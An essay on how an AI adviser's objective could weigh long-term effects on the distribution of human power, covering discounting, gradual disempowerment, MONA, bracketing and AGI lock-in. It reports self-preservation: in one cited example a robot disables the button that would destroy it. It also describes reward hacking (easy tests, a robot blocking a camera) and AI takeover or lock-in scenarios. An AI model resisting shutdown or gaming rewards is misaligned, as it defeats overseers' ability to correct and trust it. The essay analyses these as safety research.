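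| 100 | 0.014 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |

The robot therefore chooses almost at random between two clearly different actions if a large enough future follows both. The size of F depends heavily on the robot's discount factor. If P is 1 in every future year and η is 1, year ten and all later years add about 45 to the sum at an annual discount factor of 0.99, and about 6 at 0.95. A forecast of severe losses that no present action can prevent would add much more.

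Effects that fade over time are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose the chance of dispersed power is initially 70% with training and 60% with the office, and the gap fades as in the two-state model. If the adviser counted all future years at a discount factor of 0.99, it would recommend training only 50.5% of the time. If it counted the first ten years equally and ignored the rest, it would recommend training 52% of the time, even though this leaves out part of training's benefit.

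Heitzig and Potham say that delays do not change the ratios between the robot's action probabilities, and that this also discourages it from disempowering people in the far future. This is true if a delay multiplies every term by the same factor, because the factor cancels out. But the years of waiting add their own terms. If two actions lead to the same thirty years, with a term of 0.5 in each year, and then to terms of 1 and 2, the delay reduces the gap between the actions from 1 bit to 0.08 bits at a discount factor of 0.99. The preference ratio falls from 32:1 to 1.3:1.

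A developer could compensate by raising βᵣ, but restoring the ratio of 32 when F is 10 would require a βᵣ of about 40. With that value, the robot would favour the better action by about a trillion to one in a choice with no shared future, and would lose the caution that Heitzig and Potham wanted. The developer could also subtract F before taking the logarithm, but that would be a different objective, and in a realistic model it would be hard to identify exactly which part of the future two actions share.

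### What a short horizon leaves out

In the two-state model, training adds 2 expected years of dispersed power, but a ten-year cut-off counts only 0.8 of them. This loss may be harmless when the adviser compares two projects whose effects fade at the same rate, because the ranking stays the same. It matters more when the adviser weighs a project's benefit against its cost, or when one project's effects come later or last longer than the other's.

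With a ten-year cut-off, an evaluator also can't distinguish an effect that fades from one that is partly permanent. In the version of the model where either state can become permanent, the first ten years again contain about 0.8 extra expected years of dispersed power. After that, the total grows without limit in this version but rises only to 2 in the version where the effect fades.

A discount factor can lead a planner to put off a worthwhile project forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that a planner minimising discounted costs may never reach a goal, even if a route to it exists. Suppose a region loses one unit of power every year, and a reform would increase the loss to three units a year for five years and then end it. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the planner starts the reform. With 0.9, it waits, and since it faces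 the same choice each year, it never starts.

Extending the horizon slightly doesn't always bring the planner closer to the right answer. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple fork where the left branch is best for very small and very large discount factors, and the right branch is best for those in between. The same could happen if a central office improved services within two years, strengthened the governor over the next fifteen, and later exposed so much corruption that power became more dispersed than before. An adviser that extended its horizon from two years to fifteen would switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

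A short horizon also reduces the value of gathering information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that gives extra value to information with one that plans only for rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two behaved identically in a diagnosis task and a gambling task, because neither looked far enough ahead to benefit from several observations. At 0.99, the agent that gave extra value to information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher in the diagnosis task and 22 points higher in the gambling task. A regional adviser with a short horizon would similarly see little point in a five-year trial to find out whether trained councils become local elites.

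### Gradual disempowerment

Some of the most serious effects on human power could take decades to appear. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels or deliberately seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people reasonably well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because institutions depend on human work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If machines do most of the work, that reason weakens. Companies and governments that hand over more tasks would tend to outcompete those that don't, and the companies that profit could use their wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them. They think that people's loss of control could become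 permanent, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

This argument is hypothetical. Voters and owners might notice the decline and reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would be losing the influence they need to do so, and whether they would act in time is uncertain.

A short horizon could miss such a decline. Suppose that handing the region's routine decisions to AI raises aggregate power by 0.1 bits in the first year, but the benefit falls by 0.01 bits each year and eventually turns into a loss. The yearly changes sum to +0.55 over the first ten years but −1.35 over thirty, so an adviser with a ten-year cut-off approves the handover. If the region hands over its decisions one department at a time, the adviser could approve every handover.

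Heitzig and Potham's measure could make the decline even harder to see, because a person's capability includes whatever they can achieve with the robot's help. Residents who can no longer run their own affairs would still score highly as long as the system served them well. The loss appears in the calculation only if the modeller includes realistic rates of failure and corruption and uses a horizon long enough for them to matter.

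### Estimating distant effects from early ones

Waiting thirty years to see what a project did is usually impractical, but some of its early effects may predict later ones well. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a way to use early effects for this purpose.

In the council example, researchers would first collect data on regions where they know how dispersed power was after thirty years. They would use this data to estimate how well early indicators, such as contested council seats and the share of spending that towns control, predict that outcome. They would then measure the same indicators three years after some regions had trained their councils and others had built an office. The surrogate index is the long-term outcome that the indicators predict, and the estimated long-term effect is the difference between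 the two groups' average index.

Suppose 70% of the regions with training have strong councils after three years, compared with 40% of those with an office. If power was dispersed thirty years later in 65% of past regions with strong councils and 45% of those without, training raises the estimated chance of dispersed power by 0.3 × 20, or 6 percentage points, relative to an office.

The estimate is correct only under three assumptions:

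- The two groups of regions were comparable before the projects began.
- The project affects the long-term outcome only through the early indicators.
- The indicators predict the outcome in the new regions in the same way as they did in the old ones.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. From employment in the first year and a half, they estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data. The index can give a more precise estimate than the actual outcome because it leaves out much of the later variation in employment that is unrelated to the programme.

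Employment eighteen months after training is closely related to employment over the next few years. The link between council elections and the distribution of power thirty years later is probably much weaker. If training also created local elites who did not show up in the indicators, and they lowered the chance of dispersed power by 8 points, the true effect would be −2 points instead of 6. Researchers can look for such effects by adding indicators and checking whether the estimate changes, but they can't rule them out.

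Gradual disempowerment would break the third assumption. In the past, power may have stayed dispersed in regions with high turnout and busy councils because their governments needed residents' work and taxes. If that need disappears, turnout could stay high for years while residents lose influence, and the index would wrongly predict a good outcome.

### Short horizons with human approval

Another way to avoid long calculations is to have the AI system consider only its next step and let people judge whether that step makes sense in the long run. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to stop systems from learning multi-step plans that earn high rewards in ways their designers did not intend and might not recognise.

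In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. With MONA, each step is reinforced only by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is based on what the step is expected to achieve, not on its actual later results. Training therefore doesn't reward the system for using one step to make a later reward easier to get.

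Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings, with automated judgements in place of a human overseer's. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, while MONA did not. In another, a simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and collect rewards for extra boxes, while with MONA it pushed one box and stopped.

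The method relies on the overseer to recognise good steps in advance. A system trained this way may miss a good long-term plan whose early steps look pointless to people, and it can still exploit a mistake that benefits it within a single step. The experiments covered short tasks, not decisions with effects over decades.

MONA would remove one dangerous incentive for the regional adviser, because training would not reward it for making officials depend on it in year two so that they followed its advice in year ten. But someone would still have to judge whether training councils or building an office would lead to a better distribution of power thirty years later, and the forecasting records give little reason to think officials can do this well. Officials could also approve each step of a gradual loss of control because each step brings an immediate benefit. After relying on the adviser for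 ten years, they may be worse at judging its proposals than at the start.

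## Arguments for and against discounting or ignoring distant effects on power

Errors in a world model are one reason to plan less far ahead, which weakens as the model improves. Two other reasons for discounting don't depend on the model's quality. Later people's power might matter less, or an action's effect on power might not last. These two are easy to confuse because either could lead a developer to choose the same discount factor.

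### Does later power matter less?

Economists use the term "pure time preference" for valuing a benefit less just because it comes later. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, one resident's loss of power today counts as much as the same loss for each of 169 residents a century from now, even if those future residents are certain to exist.

The standard objection to discounting is that when a loss occurs does not affect how bad it is for the person who suffers it. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) cites his view with approval.

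A government may owe more to its present residents than to strangers, but that doesn't support a weight that falls by the same percentage every year. Someone born in 150 years is no closer to today's officials than someone born in 200 years, yet an annual factor of 0.95 gives the earlier person 13 times the weight.

The robot's discount factor in Heitzig and Potham's objective is of this kind. Under one of their axioms, impatience, a history gets better if a larger amount of power swaps places with a smaller amount just before it. A region with 3 bits of aggregate power this year and 1 bit next year therefore scores higher than one with 1 bit this year and 3 bits next year, even when nothing is uncertain. Heitzig and Potham present impatience as a fairly standard assumption. They don't need discounting to keep the sum over future years finite, because their models always end.

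They give a different reason for discounting a person's own goals, which is that goals can become irrelevant over time. Evidence could support or refute this claim.

A developer who discounts distant effects because they fade risks counting the fading twice. In the two-state model of the region, training's 10-point advantage shrinks to 2.1 points by year thirty because the model already accounts for the chance that power changes hands. Also multiplying by 0.95 for each year would leave about 0.5 points.

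### Effects that later events cancel

The best-known model of impermanence is in the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), which examines the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on the very distant future. The model describes actions that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Each year there is a probability r that some outside event cancels the difference the action made. If the action secured a good constitution, a war could later destroy it, or a later reform could have introduced the same constitution even without the action. Either way, the state of the world no longer depends on the original action.

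The two-state model turns out to be a case of this with r at 5%. Imagine a 5% chance each year of an upheaval that leaves power dispersed with a probability of 60% and concentrated with a probability of 40%, whatever came before. This produces exactly the yearly switching chances of 2% and 3% used earlier. If an action raises the probability of the better state by p, and that state is worth v more per year, the expected gain over a very long future is about

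p × v / r

For training, that is 0.1 × 1 / 0.05, or 2 extra years of dispersed power, as before.

Tarsney compared two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, while research on preventing pandemics would slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Tarsney set p, the size of that reduction, very low, at 2 in 100 trillion. The money pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work people will do in the next thousand years. p would have this value if all of that work together could shift the probability by one percentage point.

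Thornley, in *Summary*, a digest of the paper, gives the values of r below which the research is the better choice:

| Assumption about the far future | Research wins if r is below | Average time until a cancelling event |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth and stop growing in number | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| The same, but with a larger p and 100 times today's value | 0.006 | 170 years |
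| People settle other star systems | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |

In the middle row, p is one in ten billion. The thresholds differ so much because they depend on both how much is at stake each year and how long the difference lasts.

Tarsney says the same model could describe efforts to improve political institutions. Political arrangements seem unlikely to meet the stricter thresholds without some new way of preserving them, since 7,400 years is longer than states have existed. If upheavals cancel the effects of a regional reform once a century on average, 63% of its total benefit falls within the first hundred years.

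Tarsney's argument about space settlement relies on value that grows with the cube of time, but a constant discount factor eventually outweighs that growth. With a factor of 0.99 a year, the discounted value of each year peaks after about 300 years and then shrinks towards zero. A developer who picks that factor has decided, before looking at any evidence about r, that the very distant future hardly matters.

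Uncertainty about the model strengthens the case for longtermism. In an example from Thornley, someone assigns small probabilities to space settlement, to a very low r and to enormous future populations. The pandemic research then has over a hundred billion times the expected value of the health programmes. But this result depends on a combination of events with a probability of perhaps one in a trillion. Someone could use the same reasoning to argue for training councillors, because one of them might influence the constitution of a future galaxy. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism may depend on being willing to act on such small probabilities.

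David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has argued that repeated risks also limit what a single success is worth. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he showed that if the risk of extinction is the same every century, removing all of it for one century adds only one expected century of survival. By the same arithmetic, if there is a 20% chance each century that the region permanently loses its dispersed power, removing this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries with dispersed power from 4 to 5. If the risk is 1% a century, removing it once raises the number from 99 to 100.

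A project that lowers this century's risk by one percentage point therefore gains a twentieth of a century in the dangerous region and a whole century in the safe one. Preventing a takeover now has very large long-term value only if the danger is much lower afterwards. Thorstad also argued in *The Scope of Longtermism* that an action's distant effects rarely outweigh everything else, because most actions either have almost no chance of a large lasting effect or have similar chances of good and bad ones.

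### When the rate of fading is unknown

Nobody knows how quickly effects on regional power fade, and using an average of the possible rates underestimates distant effects. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that when the correct constant discount rate is uncertain, the equivalent rate falls over time towards the lowest rate considered possible.

Suppose rates of 1% and 5% a year are equally likely:

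| | Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 100 | Year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect left at 1% a year | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Share left at 5% a year | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 48% | 19% | 0.002% |
| Single rate that gives this average | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The single rate starts near 3% and falls because the 5% case soon contributes almost nothing. After a century, the 1% case accounts for over 98% of the expected remaining effect. An adviser that assumed 3% throughout would expect 0.5 points of training's 10-point advantage to remain by then, but averaging the two cases gives 1.9 points.

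This works only if the true rate is unknown but stays the same. If each year's rate were independently 1% or 5% with equal probability, the equivalent rate would be 3% at every date. Regions probably fall between these cases, since some have stable institutions for generations and then lose them.

Governments have applied Weitzman's idea to public projects. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance, for example, used a discount rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years and lowered it in steps to 1% after three centuries. Such rates also account for economic growth, so they can't be applied to power without adjustment.

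A falling discount rate conflicts with another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, which says that adding the same opening years to two histories never changes which is better. For example, with the average weights in the table, a benefit of 1 now is better than a benefit of 1.5 in twenty years, which is worth only 0.88. If the same hundred years are added before both, the benefits are worth 0.19 and 0.23, so the later one is better. Because the axiom excludes such reversals, Heitzig and Potham get a constant discount factor.

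The developer can combine the two approaches by using the constant factor to express how much later power matters and the world model to represent uncertainty about how long effects last. For example, the model could initially assign equal probability to two versions of the region, one where differences fade slowly and one where they fade fast. A model with a single best-guess rate would miss the slow version, which accounts for nearly all the distant effects.

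### Bracketing

Discounting by date treats all effects in a given year alike, although an adviser may understand some of them much better than others. Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which sorts effects by how well one can judge them. A decision-maker who has no idea which option is better for some people sets those people aside and decides by the effects on everyone else.

They represent cluelessness with imprecise probabilities. Suppose the adviser's estimates of how much more power each group would have with training than with the central office are as follows, in arbitrary units:

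| Group | Advantage of training |
|---|---|
| Town residents, first ten years | +4 |
| Capital residents, first ten years | −1 |
| Everyone after year thirty | between −12 and +12 |
| Total | between −9 and +15 |

The total could favour either project. If we set aside the people after year thirty, training is better by 3. Kollin and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that the donor in Mogensen's example should choose malaria nets over wishes for sick children.

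Their method requires total value to be the sum of the values for different people. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure meets this condition when η and ρ are both 1, because the robot then adds one term for each person in each year before taking the logarithm.

Bracketing has two versions. In the bottom-up version, the adviser considers people one at a time and drops everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can give absurd results. Suppose a court will settle a dispute between the north and the south of the region, and nobody can say how likely either ruling is. Training would give 10 units to one side and the office would give 20 units to the other, but the ruling determines which side benefits from which project. Training would also give 1 unit to people on the coast. The office is better whatever the court decides, by 20 units to 11. But whether northerners gain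 more from training or the office depends on the ruling, and the same is true of southerners, so the adviser drops both groups and chooses training because it benefits people on the coast.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version, in which the adviser looks for the largest groups whose combined result is clear. Here that group is the entire population, so the office wins. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* calls their rejection of the bottom-up version ill-motivated. The essay shared second place in an online competition about cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Two of the three judges, Clifton and DiGiovanni, co-wrote the paper that the essay criticises.

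The top-down version sometimes gives no answer, because several largest groups can favour different options. It can also rank options in a circle. In this example, adapted from Kollin and colleagues, the probability of the ruling is again completely unknown:

| Plan | Coast | Inland, if the court says yes | Inland, if the court says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

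The inland result doesn't clearly favour A or B, so the adviser compares them on the coast, where A is better. It ranks B above C for the same reason. But it ranks C above A, because C's total is higher under both rulings. If the adviser started with A and expected to be offered B and then C, it would foresee ending up with B, which it ranks below A. To avoid that, it would accept a slightly worse version of A at the outset, although it could have kept A itself by refusing both offers.

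Kollin and colleagues avoid such losses by having the decision-maker compare complete plans. The decision-maker first rejects any plan that involves choosing something worse under every admissible probability function, then brackets only among the remaining plans. They aren't confident that this is the best solution, and they say it may not always recommend gathering information when it should. If a five-year study could show whether trained councils become local elites, the decision-maker would no longer have to ignore the people after year thirty. But a rule that ignores those people until the study is done may not recommend paying for it.

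It is also unclear whom the adviser should compare, because the choice of project changes which people are later born. If not existing counts as zero, one future resident is clearly better off with training and another with the office, and the adviser may again be clueless about their combined total. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead, such as one valley in year sixty, regardless of who lives there.

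The worst problem for an objective meant to prevent gradual disempowerment is that near benefits are usually clearer than distant harms. An adviser that used bracketing could therefore approve handing routine decisions to AI, as one with a ten-year cut-off would. It would reject the handover only if the distant harm outweighed the benefits under every admissible probability function.

### Choosing what is good enough in most futures

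Another approach is to look for a policy that does acceptably well in as many futures as possible, rather than trying to find the best one. Planners at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, do this by using computer models to test policies against thousands of possible futures. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad call this norm robust satisficing and assess it in *Tough Enough?* (2022).

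In the earlier example, the expected score is 0.84 with the office and falls from 0.885 to 0.827 with training as e, the probability that trained councils become local elites, rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The choice then depends on what counts as acceptable:

| Lowest acceptable score | Training is acceptable | The office is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | for every e | for every e |
| 0.83 | if e is below 0.77 | for every e |
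| 0.85 | if e is below 0.56 | never |

A cautious planner who wants at least 0.83 chooses the office, and a more ambitious one who wants 0.85 chooses training. The adviser needs a reason for the threshold, and the region's people may be better placed than a developer to give one. The office also looks robust partly because the example fixes its chance of dispersed power at 50%, and a wider range would remove much of its advantage.

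Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the norm relies on hidden probabilities. To say that a project does well in "most" futures, a planner has to count them, and the count depends on how the planner divides them up. If a modeller writes ten scenarios in which councils become elites and two in which they don't, training will look fragile. Weighting the scenarios by likelihood would solve this, but planners turned to the method because they didn't trust such weights. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the most robust option.

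### Keeping the choice open

A mistake about an action's distant effects does less damage if the action is easy to undo. In the 1970s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible project is less worthwhile when people expect to learn more later, because it takes away their chance to use what they learn.

Suppose residents can find out soon after the training whether their councils are becoming local elites and, if so, replace the programme with the office. The expected score with training is then at least 0.853 for every e from 0.2 to 0.8, compared with 0.84 for the office, so training is now better under every admissible probability function.

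This depends on whether the residents could make the change, since an established local elite might stop them. Even in the worst case, where e is 0.8, training is still the better option if they have more than a 50% chance of success. An adviser could estimate that chance from how often regions have closed similar programmes, which is much easier than estimating who will hold power in thirty years.

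Heitzig and Potham derive a similar caution from their measure. Once a robot carries out an irreversible order, the person who gave it can no longer change their mind, so delay leaves them with more power for a while. For a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time and discounts their goals by 1% per step, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot will most likely ask for one confirmation before it obeys.

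A drawback of the same reasoning is that it can lead a robot to prevent its own destruction. In most versions of another example in the same paper, the robot lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because it treats its destruction as a permanent loss of human power. An adviser that kept every other choice open could make itself impossible to remove.

A general preference for reversible actions would also count against some of the best protections for dispersed power, such as constitutional rules meant to make it hard to abolish elections or extend a president's term. Doing nothing can also be irreversible if officials gradually lose the skills they would need to manage without the adviser. A better test is whether ordinary residents could still reverse a decision later, including a decision to leave things as they are.

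### How AI could make a distribution of power permanent

The main objection to cutting off or heavily discounting the future is that some decisions may determine who has power for an extremely long time. With an annual discount factor of 0.99, all future years together count as much as 100 years at today's weight. A regime that concentrates power for a million years therefore counts hardly more than one that does so for a thousand.

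Historically, concentrated power has ended because rulers died, heirs disagreed, soldiers refused orders or foreign rivals won. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could remove these causes of change. Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. People could store a detailed statement of an institution's goals, or AI systems that hold those goals, in many digital copies. Error correction would keep the copies identical for as long as someone maintained them.
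2. AI systems could run the institution and serve as its police and army. They would not age, and the institution could compare them with the stored originals to detect any change in their goals.
3. If the institution were stronger than all its rivals, nobody outside it could overthrow it.

They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is a claim about what would be technically possible, not about how likely anyone is to build one.

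*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill, answers the objection that the effects of present actions will wash out unless those actions prevent extinction. His summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists six developments that could make other effects last: AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, space settlement, immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability to change oneself in lasting ways. For example, an immortal ruler would leave no succession crisis, and a government that designed its own citizens could make them loyal. MacAskill isn't very confident that these developments will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that influencing how they happen is valuable.

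A regime can become permanent even if it is vulnerable at first. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. Suppose a ruler has a 50% chance of losing power in the first decade and uses each decade to halve the risk in the next. The ruler has a 33% chance of staying in power for thirty years and a 29% chance of never losing it. If the risk stayed at 50% a decade, the chance of lasting thirty years would be 12.5%, and the ruler would certainly fall eventually. Thirty years of data would hardly reveal such a large difference in long-run outcomes.

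The argument assumes that developers can give AI systems exact goals and keep them fixed, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Copying a constitution perfectly doesn't settle how to apply it to situations its writers never imagined, and different interpretations could divide the institution. Identical systems would also have the same weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one could work on all of them. The third step assumes that one institution dominates, which rival states would try hard to prevent.

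AI systems might instead take power for themselves. Some researchers have supported this worry with mathematical theorems about when artificial agents would tend to seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Even if this argument is right, people could use obedient AI systems to entrench their own rule.

These doubts make permanent lock-in seem less likely, but an effect can last for centuries without being permanent. An action can make a permanent expected difference only if at least two permanent outcomes are possible. The same technology could make a second one possible by enforcing a constitution that keeps power dispersed.

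### Persistence without a known direction

Lock-in makes an effect last longer, but we can't infer from it whether the effect is good. In the formula p × v / r, a smaller r enlarges a harmful effect as much as a beneficial one. Tarsney notes that p can be negative, but the model applies to someone who already believes it is positive.

Kollin and colleagues think people often can't know whether an action will help bring about a better permanent outcome. They rely on Friederich's argument that attempts to do so may backfire. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Studying new pathogens to prevent a pandemic could help someone build a biological weapon, and public warnings about catastrophes could give dangerous people ideas for causing them.

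Hilary Greaves and MacAskill are more optimistic. In 2021 they wrote that no reasonable set of probability estimates would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only a thousandth of a life per $100. Kollin and colleagues reply that this is too confident, given how little anyone knows about the far future. MacAskill is cautious about particular projects. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he describes his suggestions as potential actions that nobody has examined in depth, though he accepts that the case for such work depends on them.

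In the council example, the adviser would need very precise knowledge. With a lock-in of ten thousand years, training would lose its 2-year advantage if it raised the chance of permanently concentrated power by just 0.02 percentage points. If the usual chance is 1%, detecting a difference that small would take about two million regions with each project. All of them would need to have reached the point where lock-in is possible, which no region has yet done.

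The adviser would have to rely on reasoning about mechanisms. Trained councils could resist a governor who tried to make his rule permanent, whereas the office would help him. But divided towns might be too slow to stop a well-organised outsider, and a strong regional government might be able to stop him. Nobody can currently say how likely that is to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

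Some decisions affect lock-in more directly, and the direction of their effects may be easier to judge. Suppose the governor proposes that AI systems enforce the region's laws under rules that no later government can change. Rejecting the proposal keeps both concentrated and dispersed power possible, whereas accepting it could make any mistake in the rules permanent. One argument for accepting is that a worse ruler might otherwise impose worse rules first. But the adviser could recommend a version that expires after ten years unless the residents vote to renew it, provided that people outside the system can switch it off.
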